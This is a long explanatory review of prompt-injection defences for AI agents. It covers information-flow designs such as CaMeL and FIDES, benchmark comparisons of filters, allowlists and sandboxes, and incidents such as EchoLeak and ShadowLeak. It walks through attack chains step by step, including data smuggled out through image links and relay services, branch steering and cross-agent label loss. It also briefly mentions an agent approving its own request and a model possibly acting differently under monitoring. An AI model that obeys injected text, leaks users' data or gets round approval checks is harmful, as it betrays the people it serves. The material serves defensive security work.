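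Suppose the sales manager asks the assistant to summarise a customer's latest email and send the summary to a colleague in the legal team. The planner receives only this request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program, which in simplified form might be:

```
email = find_latest_email(sender=customer)
summary = ask_reader("Summarise this email", email)
send_email(to=legal_colleague, body=summary)
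```

The interpreter runs the first line, stores the email and tags it. The planner never receives the text. On the second line, the interpreter passes the email to the reader, a model with no tools, and tags the summary according to the email it came from. Before running the third line, the interpreter compares the tags with the company's policy, then either sends the message or refuses.

If the email contains an instruction to forward the manager's mailbox to an outsider, the reader may try to follow it but has no tool to carry it out, and no line in the program forwards the mailbox. The attacker can influence only the summary's content.

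This protection requires the planner to write code for data it hasn't seen. When Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, they therefore had to add the exact format of each tool's results to that tool's description. The planner's code can include branches, such as "if the customer wants a meeting, add it to the calendar", and the email then determines which branch runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and do not count it as a breach, since the planner wrote every branch in advance.

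### FIDES: labels for integrity and secrecy

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the planner work step by step and see results from trusted sources. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, query an isolated reader about its contents, or open it. Opening it makes the planner's context untrusted, which restricts what the agent may do afterwards.

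Every value has an integrity label, either trusted or untrusted, and a secrecy label, which can be a list of the people who may read it. A value made from x and y is trusted only if both are trusted, and

readers(result) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

Costa and colleagues take an email's readers to be its sender and recipients. The sales manager's request then produces these labels:

| Value | Source | Integrity | Who may read it |
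|---|---|---|---|
| The request | Sales manager | Trusted | Anyone |
| The legal colleague's address | The request | Trusted | Anyone |
| The email | Customer | Untrusted | Customer and sales manager |
| The summary | The reader, using the email | Untrusted | Customer and sales manager |

FIDES treats the request as public by default, so the company would need a stricter label for requests that contain secrets.

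Suppose the company adopts a rule for outgoing mail like those Microsoft has tested. The rule allows a message to go out if trusted text determined both whether to send it and who receives it, or if every recipient already has permission to read the content.

| Proposed action | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Send the summary to the legal colleague without opening the email | Allowed | The manager's request determined the action and the recipient. |
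| Send the summary to an unknown address that the reader found in the email | Refused | The address is untrusted, and its owner may not read the email. |
| Open the email, then send the summary to the legal colleague | Needs approval | The planner's context is now untrusted, and the colleague is not one of the email's readers. |
| Open the email, then send the customer a rival's contract | Needs approval | The context is untrusted, and the customer may not read that contract. |
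| Open the email, then send the summary to the customer | Allowed | The customer may already read everything in it. |

Ordinary permissions and a sandbox would both let the rival's contract out, but the labels distinguish that message from a legitimate one.

Some tasks depend on hidden text. When the manager asks for a calendar entry only if the customer wants a meeting, FIDES can restrict the reader's answer to yes or no. The company may decide to let this answer influence a trusted action because it carries only one bit of information, but a malicious email can still make the answer wrong.

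### Tasks completed and attacks stopped

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. The table gives the percentage completed with OpenAI's o1 model without any attacks. The last row is the average across suites, weighted by the number of tasks in each.

| Suite | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 70.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
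| Travel | 82.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 96.2 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 87.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |
| All tasks | 80.6 | 45.1 | 61.6 |

Adding label checks to an ordinary agent nearly halved its completion rate. Hiding untrusted text in variables, as FIDES does, recovered some of the loss, but FIDES's completion rate was still 19 percentage points below that of an agent with no protection. Completion rates fell most in banking and Slack, because over 40% of their tasks require the agent to choose its next action based on what it reads, compared with only 5% of office tasks.

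The attack tests used GPT-4o and one standard type of injected instruction. Attacks succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES with its label checks off. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either. The checks therefore stopped the attacks, while hiding the text mainly kept the agent useful. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded a few successes with the checks on, but Costa and colleagues discounted them after inspection because the policy had blocked the tool, or the attack had only changed the wording of an answer or caused an action that the policy allowed.

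*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while task performance remained comparable. A later replication found a much higher cost. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on the banking suite and compared it with their own agent, Randori. These are their results with GPT-5.2:

| System | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks resisted |
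|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, label checks off | 32 of 48 | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL, label checks on | 18 of 48 | 231 of 231 |
| Randori, label checks on | 36 of 48 | 430 of 432 |

The 48 runs are 16 tasks repeated three times, so the size of these gaps is uncertain. Some of CaMeL's attack runs also did not finish. Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. Its planner can declare in advance that a particular piece of untrusted data may influence a trusted action, which Garby and colleagues call endorsement. Without it, Randori completed fewer tasks on the two other models they tested, so part of its advantage comes from looser rules.

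Garby and colleagues also found that in 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attacker needed an action that a plan for the task would never include. Planning before reading usually defeats such attacks without any labels, so a near-perfect score on the whole suite is little evidence of how well the label checks work.

In one exception, a task told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and CaMeL's planner wrote a program with a branch for every tool. Whoever wrote the file could then choose any tool, and an attack succeeded with the label checks off.

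AgentDojo is also becoming too easy a test to measure the newest models' security. In a version that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted for teams of agents, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks with no added defence, and Claude Fable 5 let through 1.5%. The researchers warn that adaptive attacks might succeed more often. Designs that track data with labels should resist adaptive attacks better than a trained model does, because the wording of an attack can't change a label, but only for the actions their policies cover.

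### Extra computation and fewer approvals

*ToolFence* (2026) reran CaMeL's official code and found it significantly slower than defences that filter or rewrite prompts. For a single task, CaMeL may write a program, run it, rewrite it after an error and call the reader several times. FIDES also makes extra model calls, partly because its planner sends the reader one question at a time. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the running time of such methods as a limitation for agents that must respond quickly.

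Stronger models seem to cope better with planning without seeing the data. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran CaMeL without any data policies, so these losses do not include tasks that a policy would have blocked.

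*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* argues that such comparisons are unfair to protected agents, because an unprotected agent in a real product often has to ask a person before every consequential action, while a protected one has to ask only when the labels don't settle whether the action is allowed. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini and no approvals available, an ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks, FIDES completed 50.1%, and PRUDENTIA, Microsoft's 2026 successor to FIDES, completed 59.1%. PRUDENTIA gives the planner the labels and policies, so the planner can look for a way to do the task without approval.

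PRUDENTIA can also ask a person to endorse a piece of data. If a harmless email lists ten jobs for the assistant, the person can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. With o4-mini, the tasks PRUDENTIA completed needed a total of 19.2 approvals per benchmark run, averaged over five runs, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

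Endorsement makes a single careless click more dangerous. If the manager endorses an email without noticing a hidden instruction, the planner can act on it without asking again. The tests can't measure this risk because they assume a person would stop any attack. Anthropic's experience with approval fatigue makes that assumption doubtful.

### What the proofs cover

CaMeL's separation is meant to ensure that text returned by a tool can't add an action to the plan. FIDES also offers a secrecy guarantee called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the company's data that contain the same public information but may contain different secrets. Let g be the combined effect of the operations the agent performed. Explicit secrecy requires that

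if d₁ and d₂ agree on all public data, so do g(d₁) and g(d₂).

The agent therefore can't copy a contract, or anything computed from it, into a public place. But the guarantee holds g fixed, so an outsider may still learn something from which operations the agent chose. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding almost every public action after the agent had read a secret. Garby and colleagues close it for programs written in their own language, with a proof checked by computer. Their guarantee still allows information to leak based on whether a program finishes.

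All these guarantees hold only if the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy, the labels and policy are correct, and mediation is complete.

Labels can be wrong from the start. For example, the sender may have shown an email to people who are not on its address lines. In the memory attacks that Karamchandani and colleagues tested, false records were presented as the agent's own verified work and passed a check on their origin. A company could also relabel a document as trusted once an injection classifier has passed it, as Costa and colleagues mention, but the guarantee would then be no more reliable than the classifier.

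A policy can let data leak even when every label is correct. Suppose the sales manager asks the assistant to send a customer whichever contract the customer's email mentions. The reader, not the planner, opens the email and extracts the contract's name. The example company's rule allows the message because the manager chose the action and the recipient. A malicious customer could name a rival's contract and receive it.

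A stricter rule would always require every recipient to be a permitted reader. That would stop the theft, but it would also stop the manager from sending the summary to the legal colleague until someone added the colleague to the email's readers. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes a newer system, Agent-Sentry, that tracks whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive arguments of a tool call. This tracking could catch the theft if a rule treated the contract's name as a sensitive argument.

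### Where the tracking breaks

Complete mediation requires the software to carry labels through every step, and Garby and colleagues found places where CaMeL loses them. Inserting untrusted text into a longer piece of text could make the result count as trusted. CaMeL also labels a variable as secret when a decision based on secret data changes it. It doesn't add the label when the decision leaves the variable unchanged, even though the unchanged value can also reveal the decision.

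CaMeL can also leak data through the loop that reruns its program after a failure, because this loop is outside the interpreter. An attempt can reveal one bit of a secret by whether the policy refuses it, and repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret. Garby and colleagues demonstrated these leaks with constructed examples, not thefts from working systems.

Labels can also disappear when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

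The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separately protected agents had crossed between agents in this way.

FIDES normally checks tool calls but not the final answer shown to the user, so an image in that answer could carry data out unchecked. The company would have to apply the policy to answers as well, or prevent them from loading outside content.

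### False summaries and other remaining risks

A malicious customer can't make the assistant send the summary to a stranger, but can make the reader write that the company has already agreed to a discount. The legal colleague then receives a false statement from a trusted assistant. FIDES does not prevent this, but it still labels the text as untrusted. The company could show that label beside the summary.

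Labels are also little help when the user asks the agent to follow an outsider's instructions. Both attacks that succeeded against Randori involved the same task, which required the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker replaced the file with a different payment request. Endorsement let the file influence the payment, and blocking that influence would also have blocked the task. Garby and colleagues point out that other systems, including CaMeL, have trouble with similar cases, and regard such cases as a limit of information-flow control in general.

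FIDES's secrecy model does not cover timing or packet sizes. The language model can also misinterpret an honest request and send the wrong summary to a permitted reader without breaking any rule about labels.

### Two layers sharing information

Tracking does not replace access control, because the labels depend on who may read the original data, and the mail server and document store still have to determine that. A label copied from the salary spreadsheet's incorrect permissions would also be incorrect.

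Containment is still needed because a label check applies only to actions that pass through it. If an attacker uses a bug to take control of the document converter, the attacker's code can ignore the labels and open its own network connection. A sandbox can block that connection, and Commey's broker needed one for the same reason.

CaMeL and FIDES are therefore best understood as two layers sharing information. Access control supplies the list of who may read each document, and the runtime carries that list along with the data, so the check on outgoing requests can consider both the content and the destination. The example company would benefit most where the manager names the documents and recipients in advance. When the next step depends on what an email says, the company must either accept some influence from the email's author or ask a person to decide.

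## Experiments that compare the layers with one another

CaMeL and FIDES rely on several layers at once. A company choosing which control to install first also needs to know whether one layer can do another's work. Suppose the example company already has an egress allowlist and is considering an injection filter. Let r(S) be the share of attacks that expose data when only the layers in S are on. For a given set of attacks, the allowlist can stand in for the filter if

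r(allowlist) = r(allowlist, filter),

because the filter then stops nothing that the allowlist would miss. To measure this, a researcher has to run the same attacks on the same agent with each layer on and off. Most of the experiments so far tested one layer, or several versions of it.

### Prompt defences and network controls

Qianlong Lan and three colleagues at eBay compared the layers in *Silent Egress*. Their test assistant automatically fetches a preview of any web page the user mentions and adds it to the context, as many chat products do. In every test, the user asked for a summary of a page that contained an instruction to send private data to an outside server. The researchers put made-up secrets in the context and measured the attack by counting the requests that reached the server, rather than by the assistant's answer.

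With no defences, the agent contacted the server in 423 of 480 runs (88.1%). In 95% of the successful attacks, the summary on the user's screen looked harmless, so a check on the answer alone would have missed them. In 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server.

Lan and colleagues then added defences to one version of the attack, with 30 runs for each condition.

| Defence | How it works | Agent tried to send data | Data left |
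|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100% | 100% |
| Hardened system prompt | Standing instructions tell the model to obey only the user. | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Delimiters | Markers label the page's text as untrusted. | 100% | 100% |
| Hardened prompt and delimiters | | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | Code allows requests to four listed domains. | 100% | 0% |
| Redirect detection | Code blocks suspicious domains and certain words in an address. | 83.3% | 0% |
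| Keyword filter | Code blocks addresses that contain words such as "password". | 23.3% | 0% |
| Entropy detection | Code blocks values that look random, as keys do. | 0% | 0% |
| All of these | | 0% | 0% |

For this attack, the allowlist could replace the prompt defences, but not the other way round. No data leaked with the allowlist alone, while data leaked in 17 of 30 runs with only the two prompt defences on. The experiment did not include an injection classifier, so it compares containment with only the weaker forms of input filtering.

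### Why the zeros differ

The allowlist's 0% is sound but was almost guaranteed, because the researchers deliberately chose a destination that was plainly off the list. An exact rule gives the same answer every time, so 30 runs provide little more evidence than one. The result does not cover an attacker who uses an approved service, as happened with Claude Cowork. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can also take over a legitimate site or redirect a request through one. A list of four domains would stop a real assistant from fetching most of the web, and the study did not measure how much less useful that would make it.

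At least part of redirect detection's 0% comes from how the test was set up. The check blocks certain words, including "collect", and the test server received the stolen data at an address containing that word. A real attacker would choose another address. The attack in this part of the study also used no redirects, so the result doesn't measure how well the check detects them.

The entropy result is harder to explain. Entropy measures how unpredictable a string of characters is:

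H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the string made up of character i. The check blocks values longer than ten characters with H above 4. It runs after the model has written a request, so it should reduce the number of successful attempts but not the number of attempts. Yet the agent went from trying in every run to never trying. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values when such monitoring is active, but their description of the setup gives the model no way of knowing about the check, and they did not test the idea. The sample key they use elsewhere in the paper has an entropy of only about 3.85. If the agent had tried to send that key, the check would have let it through.

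With the keyword filter, attempts fell to 23.3%. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes encoded the data in a form the filter didn't recognise, but data encoded that way would have passed the filter and reached the server, and none did.

A difference between test sessions might explain both results. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) reports that the same model and prompts can give opposite outcomes after Ollama, the software running the model, reloads or changes version. Lan and colleagues also used Ollama. Whatever the cause, the zero for entropy detection is not evidence that the check blocks stolen data, because the check had none to block.

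The prompt defences' figures are also a poor guide to current products. The model had 7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and the attacks were simple and explicit. Lan and colleagues argue that stronger models may be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably. The 2026 results for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra suggest the opposite, at least for attacks that don't adapt to the model. The allowlist's result depends much less on the model, because the allowlist applies regardless of why the model makes a request.

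The study did not test data-access control. The researchers put the secrets directly into the context, where no access rule could protect them. An agent that couldn't read the secrets couldn't have sent them, but the study can't show how often a workable access rule would have kept the secrets from the agent.

### More comparisons with fixed rules

Other experiments found that fixed rules stopped attacks that got past defences inside the model. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tested agents that manage computer networks. The undefended agent chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of runs. Marking untrusted text reduced this to 18.3%, and using a second model pass to remove suspicious content reduced it to 10%. A fixed allowlist reduced it to 5%, and a policy gate, which required a trusted record that someone had authorised the action, reduced it to zero. This last result assumes that an attacker can't forge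 the record, and the benchmark counted unsafe actions rather than data leaks.

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), the important control was a filter on the model's output. A stack of defences that included the filter leaked nothing in 5,000 attacks, and the filter alone also had a leak rate of 0%. Without the filter, the same stack leaked 23 times, a rate of about 0.5%. The defences that relied on the model therefore could not quite replace the filter, though the leaks were minor.

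If the leak rate is 23 in 5,000, or about 0.5%, a test with 30 attempts would find no leak about 87% of the time. A 30-run comparison can therefore distinguish a leak rate of 0% from one of 57%, but not from one of 0.5%.

A rule written for a particular test can also look better than it would in general use. *LivePI* (2026) added seven custom rules, including protection for cryptocurrency wallet credentials, to a two-layer defence, and the attack success rate fell to 0%. Performance on ordinary tasks suffered little, but the new rules left out many of the tools those tasks used. A company can write equally precise rules only if it knows which of its resources an attacker will want.

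### Containment and the work it blocks

A sandbox could stop data from leaving the company without any other defence, but it would also block legitimate work. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, measured both effects. Their coding agent needed to upload a status report, but its sandbox blocked the network. A program outside the sandbox, which they call a host mediator, could send approved requests on the agent's behalf. The attacks were attempts to slip a secret into a request to the approved service.

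Singh and Srinivasa checked the resulting files and network requests instead of relying on the defences' own logs. In two sets of tests, with 110 and 300 runs, they observed no harm from attacks under strict sandboxing. But the agent completed only 6 of 8 ordinary tasks in one set and 12 of 24 in the other. Adding the mediator made the uploads work again, but the mediator also delivered secrets to the approved service.

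A follow-up with 80 runs tested a guard that examines each action the model proposes. In the valid runs, containment stopped the attacks that this guard missed, so it could replace the guard in those runs. Once the mediator reopened a route for legitimate uploads, both attacks of one type sent encoded secrets out through it. Singh and Srinivasa note that authorizing a destination does not authorize the data sent to it.

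These are small tests on tasks that the researchers wrote and had already explored, so the completion figures don't predict how much work a sandbox would block elsewhere. The tests do show why a comparison of layers has to count completed work, because an allowlist that permits nothing would also score 0% in *Silent Egress*.

### Four agents and sixteen attacks

*Silent Egress* left out data-access control, but Pirch and colleagues provide some evidence on whether containment can replace it. They ran 16 attacks on OpenClaw and three similar open-source agents: IronClaw, a rewrite of OpenClaw that prioritizes security; Nanobot, which has a deliberately small codebase; and Nvidia's NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox and filters its network traffic.

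Some attacks came from a person sending the agent messages, and others from a malicious skill, an add-on that anyone can publish. A monitor in the operating system's kernel recorded whether each attack had its intended effect. The researchers grouped the attacks by the mechanism that should stop them. The table shows how many of the attacks that applied to each agent succeeded.

| Mechanism that should stop the attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
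|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled tool interface | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation of users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandbox | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Network and message filtering | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protected logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| All attacks | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

NemoClaw wraps OpenClaw, so comparing the two comes close to testing the same agent with and without containment. The wrapper stopped four of the five sandbox attacks, including the theft of credentials from the user's home folder, but not the one that extracted the agent's standing instructions. It also stopped the agent from fetching an arbitrary web page. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers reached the two agents through different messaging services.

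All five attacks across users, skills and memory still worked on NemoClaw. Three revealed private information and two altered data. In one attack, a user tells the agent a secret, and another user asks for it and gets it. The sandbox can't prevent this because both users' data is inside it with the agent. Stopping the attack requires data-access control, in the form of a rule about which user may read which conversation.

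All four agents could also be made to message a stranger. NemoClaw therefore blocked one way for data to leave and left another open.

Pirch and colleagues used each project's recommended settings, so a careful administrator might have stopped more of the attacks. They counted an attack as successful if it worked once in up to three trials, which shows that a weakness exists but not how often an attacker could exploit it. They also assumed that an attacker can make the model do anything, so the main results can't show whether an input filter or a better-trained model would have stopped the same attacks.

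The main tests used an open model from the Qwen family. In an additional test with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only 5 of the 16 attacks worked on OpenClaw, a larger improvement than NemoClaw's sandbox produced with the Qwen model. But the researchers did little to adapt the attacks to GPT-5.5, and five of the attacks that failed on OpenClaw succeeded on IronClaw with the same model. Its resistance evidently depended on the agent around it or on the wording of the attack. The theft of another user's secret worked both on OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 and on NemoClaw with the Qwen model, so neither changing the model nor adding the sandbox was enough by itself to make up for the missing access rule.

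Access control also depends on containment to keep the agent from tampering with the access check. When Commey tested the broker without a sandbox around the agent, the agent could edit the record of approvals and approve its own request.

### Filters and sign-in rules

There is less evidence on input filtering and data-access control. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, built four small programs that imitate AI services and scanned them with 17 kinds of probe. One program had no defences, one had a filter that refuses known attack phrases, and one had usage limits. The fourth had both the filter and the limits, plus a sign-in requirement for its list of tools and a credential scrubber.

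The filter removed all 12 findings of one type of prompt attack. Neither the filter nor the usage limits removed any of the six findings in which anyone could read the list of tools without signing in. Those six disappeared only from the program that required a sign-in. The filter examines the text of prompts, and reading an unprotected list doesn't require a malicious prompt.

The usage limits also removed all nine findings of sensitive data disclosure. Maiorano traced this to a rate limit that interrupted the scan before it reached the step that leaked the data. An attacker who sent requests more slowly would probably have got the data, so the result doesn't show that usage limits can replace another control. As with the word "collect" in *Silent Egress*, the defence appeared to work because of a detail of the test.

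Maiorano built particular weaknesses into the imitation services, so the results largely confirm that design. They don't show how a filter and an access rule would compare in a working assistant that searches company documents.

### The comparison that is missing

Direct comparisons are generally lacking. Rashidi's July 2026 survey includes five papers on isolation designs and six on access control. None of the 11 tested its design against one from the other group on a shared benchmark. Most chose their own attacks, so their success rates can't show whether isolation or access control would work better against the same attack.

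Rashidi's search was not exhaustive and may have missed relevant work. Several of the isolation papers also have little to do with keeping data private. For example, one is about letting a person take over from an agent, and another is about undoing an agent's changes quickly. Fewer than 11 designs are therefore worth comparing for data exposure.

Researchers have directly measured whether one layer can replace another only for input filtering and containment, and mainly for injected instructions. In those tests, an allowlist or sandbox could replace prompt defences as long as the agent had no legitimate route that an attacker could also use. The only comparisons of input filtering with data-access control are artificial cases such as Maiorano's. For data-access control and containment, the four-agent study shows attacks that a sandbox misses, but no experiment has switched each layer on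 and off separately.

Rashidi proposes testing several isolation and access-control designs against an existing set of attacks, such as SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether an agent can break out of a container, or RedCode, which tests whether it will run or write risky code. Either would be a useful start, but neither is mainly about data reaching the wrong person, since an agent can leak a contract without leaving its container or running risky code.

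A better experiment would give one realistic assistant all three layers and test all eight combinations of layers on and off. The researcher would plant several kinds of failure, such as a malicious email, a cloud key in an accessible folder, a request for another user's conversation, a document the user isn't allowed to open, and a bug that gives an attacker control of one program. If the malicious email succeeded just as often after the filter was added to access control and containment, a company could do without the filter for that attack. The cloud key test would show whether a narrow read permission protects the key as well as a sandbox that hides the folder.

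Testing whole combinations of layers matters because layers often fail together. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites a seven-layer defence against model misuse in which every measurable pair of layers tended to miss the same attacks. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a stack of four defences for teams of agents. The stack cut the success rate of injection attacks from 31.2% to 4.2%. The attacks that still succeeded took forms that the input checks didn't recognise, and the other three defences didn't stop them either.

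Recording which layer stopped each attack would help explain the results but can't replace the on-and-off comparison. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) recorded this for 900 attacks on 15 combinations of agent and model. The model refused 451 of them and abandoned another 124 partway. Controls in the agent blocked 82, and 243 succeeded. The agent's controls faced only the 325 attacks that the model carried through. They stopped about 25% of those, although that was only 9.1% of all attacks. Nobody can tell from these figures how many of the other 575 they would have stopped if the model had not acted first.

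Researchers should check at the receiving end whether data reached someone with no right to it, as Lan and colleagues and Singh and Srinivasa did. They should also test every combination of layers on ordinary tasks. *Permission Denied* (2026) offers a method for this. It adds limits enforced by the operating system to an existing test of coding agents, then compares the agents' success and cost with those of unrestricted agents. The grading runs outside the sandbox, so the limits can't interfere with it.

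Such an experiment would be large but feasible. To show with 95% confidence that a combination's failure rate is below 1%, a researcher needs about 300 different attacks with no success. Five kinds of failure and eight combinations would then take

5 × 8 × 300 = 12,000 runs,

before any ordinary tasks. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* has already used a similar design for attacks on agents' memories, with nine models, six defences and 5,040 runs. The harder requirement is that attackers adapt to each combination separately. If they tuned their attacks only to beat the filter, the allowlist would look better than it is.

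## Disclosed incidents and the layer that failed in each

Working products have combined several layers for years, so disclosed incidents show how a whole system responds to an attack or a fault, which most of the experiments do not. Most published cases are demonstrations in which a researcher proves a flaw on test accounts and reports it privately, and the vendor fixes it before the details are published. A few cases put real customers' data or another company's real systems at risk.

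### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that they called EchoLeak. It could take whatever Copilot had in its context, including the victim's emails and any company files the victim could open. The attacker needed no account at the company and only had to email the victim. Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the victim didn't have to follow a link, but they did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email.

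*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public sources. The attack had to get past a classifier, a link remover and an allowlist.

The classifier looked for injected instructions in incoming text. Aim's email read like an ordinary request from one person to another, so the classifier let it through.

Copilot then retrieved the email and internal material that answered the employee's question. The instruction in the email made Copilot put the most sensitive details into a web address in its answer. Data-access control worked as designed, because Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read. Copilot still became a confused deputy for the author of the email.

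The link remover was supposed to delete links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but it missed links written in a less common way. The employee would still have had to click the link, so Aim used an image instead, which the employee's program loads automatically when it displays the answer.

The browser enforced the allowlist by refusing to load images from any address that Microsoft had not approved. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but the list included a Microsoft service that would fetch other addresses on request. The browser contacted that service, which passed the data on to the attacker.

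These defences failed for different reasons. The classifier misclassified its input, and the link remover's rule was incomplete. The allowlist worked as configured, but one entry permitted more than its creators presumably intended. Claude Cowork's proxy had the same weakness when it let files go to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service.

EchoLeak also shows why multiplying miss rates can overstate how well a layered system protects data. An attacker who sends only one email has to get past every layer on that attempt, but Aim's researchers could work on one defence at a time and keep each solution while they looked for the next. Against an attacker that patient, a second or third defence adds work but may not make the attack much less likely to succeed eventually.

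Microsoft began repairs by April and finished the fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Its record in GCVE, a public vulnerability database, gives no version number for the affected product. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Outsiders can't easily check that statement, and victims would have had little to notice because the email also told Copilot not to mention the email in its answer.

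Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing data theft from an AI product in real use, though the "theft" was a successful demonstration. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes it as an extended version of earlier attacks that leaked data when the user clicked a link.

### What would have stopped EchoLeak

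Reddy and Gujral list defences they expect would work, but they ran no experiments to test them. They expect a stricter list of approved addresses to stop the data from leaving, but don't expect the same of labels around outside text or scans for personal data in Copilot's output.

Microsoft already had a list of approved addresses, so the advice to use a strict one needs some care. The recommended list would include only addresses that belong to the company running the product and that the product needs. Microsoft owned the service that relayed the data, so ownership alone would not have excluded it. Someone would have had to check what else the service could do.

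Another of their suggestions, a signed image proxy, avoids this problem. The proxy fetches an image only if its address carries a valid, short-lived signature from the company's own software. A model manipulated by a malicious email can write any address but can't sign it, so the proxy would refuse to fetch the image. This protection fails if the signing software signs whatever address the model writes.

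Reddy and Gujral also say that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses emails from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. This rule limits what may enter the context, so it would work however the email was worded. But the example company's sales manager wants the assistant to compare a customer's email with an internal contract. To allow that, the company would have to make an exception for the customer or control the answer instead.

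Microsoft's changes seem to have combined these approaches. Reddy and Gujral mention that Copilot now removes certain links and embedded images from incoming external content, and that customers reportedly gained options to restrict outside communications in some settings. Microsoft has not published enough detail to show which change contributed most to the fix.

### Later attacks through permitted features

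In June 2026, a year after EchoLeak became public, *SearchLeak* (2026), by the data security company Varonis, described another chain of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot. One click on a link could expose emails, meeting details, company files and one-time sign-in codes. Copilot's search treated text in the link as the user's own prompt, and two conventional web bugs then helped get the data out. One was a server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a company's own server to make a request. Reddy and Gujral also classify the last step of EchoLeak as server-side request forgery.

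The link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, so The Next Web considered ordinary phishing filters unlikely to flag it. An employee trained to check where links go would also have found nothing wrong. Microsoft assigned the number CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June, rated the flaw critical and has since mitigated it. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) notes that the numerical scores were lower than that rating suggests, at 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database.

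*Reprompt* (Taler, 2026) describes an earlier Varonis demonstration against the consumer version of Copilot, in which the victim again only had to click a legitimate Microsoft link. Copilot had a safeguard against sending private data to outside addresses, but it covered only the first request. This was a failure of complete mediation, since an attacker could use the later requests, which the safeguard did not check. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time Varonis announced it in January 2026.

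The same month, the security company Miggo showed that a calendar invitation could make Google's Gemini assistant expose the recipient's private meetings. The invitation contained an instruction, which Gemini read when the recipient asked an ordinary question about their schedule. Gemini then created a new calendar event and put a summary of those meetings in its description. In many company calendars, the attacker could see that event. Google confirmed the problem and fixed it.

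Gemini already had permission to read the calendar and create events, so the leak required no sandbox escape or contact with an unknown server. An egress allowlist would not have stopped it, because the data went only to Google's own calendar service. Information-flow control fits this failure better because it would compare who can read the private meetings with who can read the new event. Asking the user before creating the event would also have given them a chance to stop the leak, provided they read the description.

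In September 2025, the security company Radware demonstrated a similar weakness in ChatGPT with an attack called ShadowLeak. A malicious email made ChatGPT's Deep Research feature take data from a connected Gmail account and send it to an outside server. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* explains that the data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer could not have seen or blocked the transfer. If the example company used such a service, an allowlist on its own network would not stop the attack, and the company would depend on the provider's containment.

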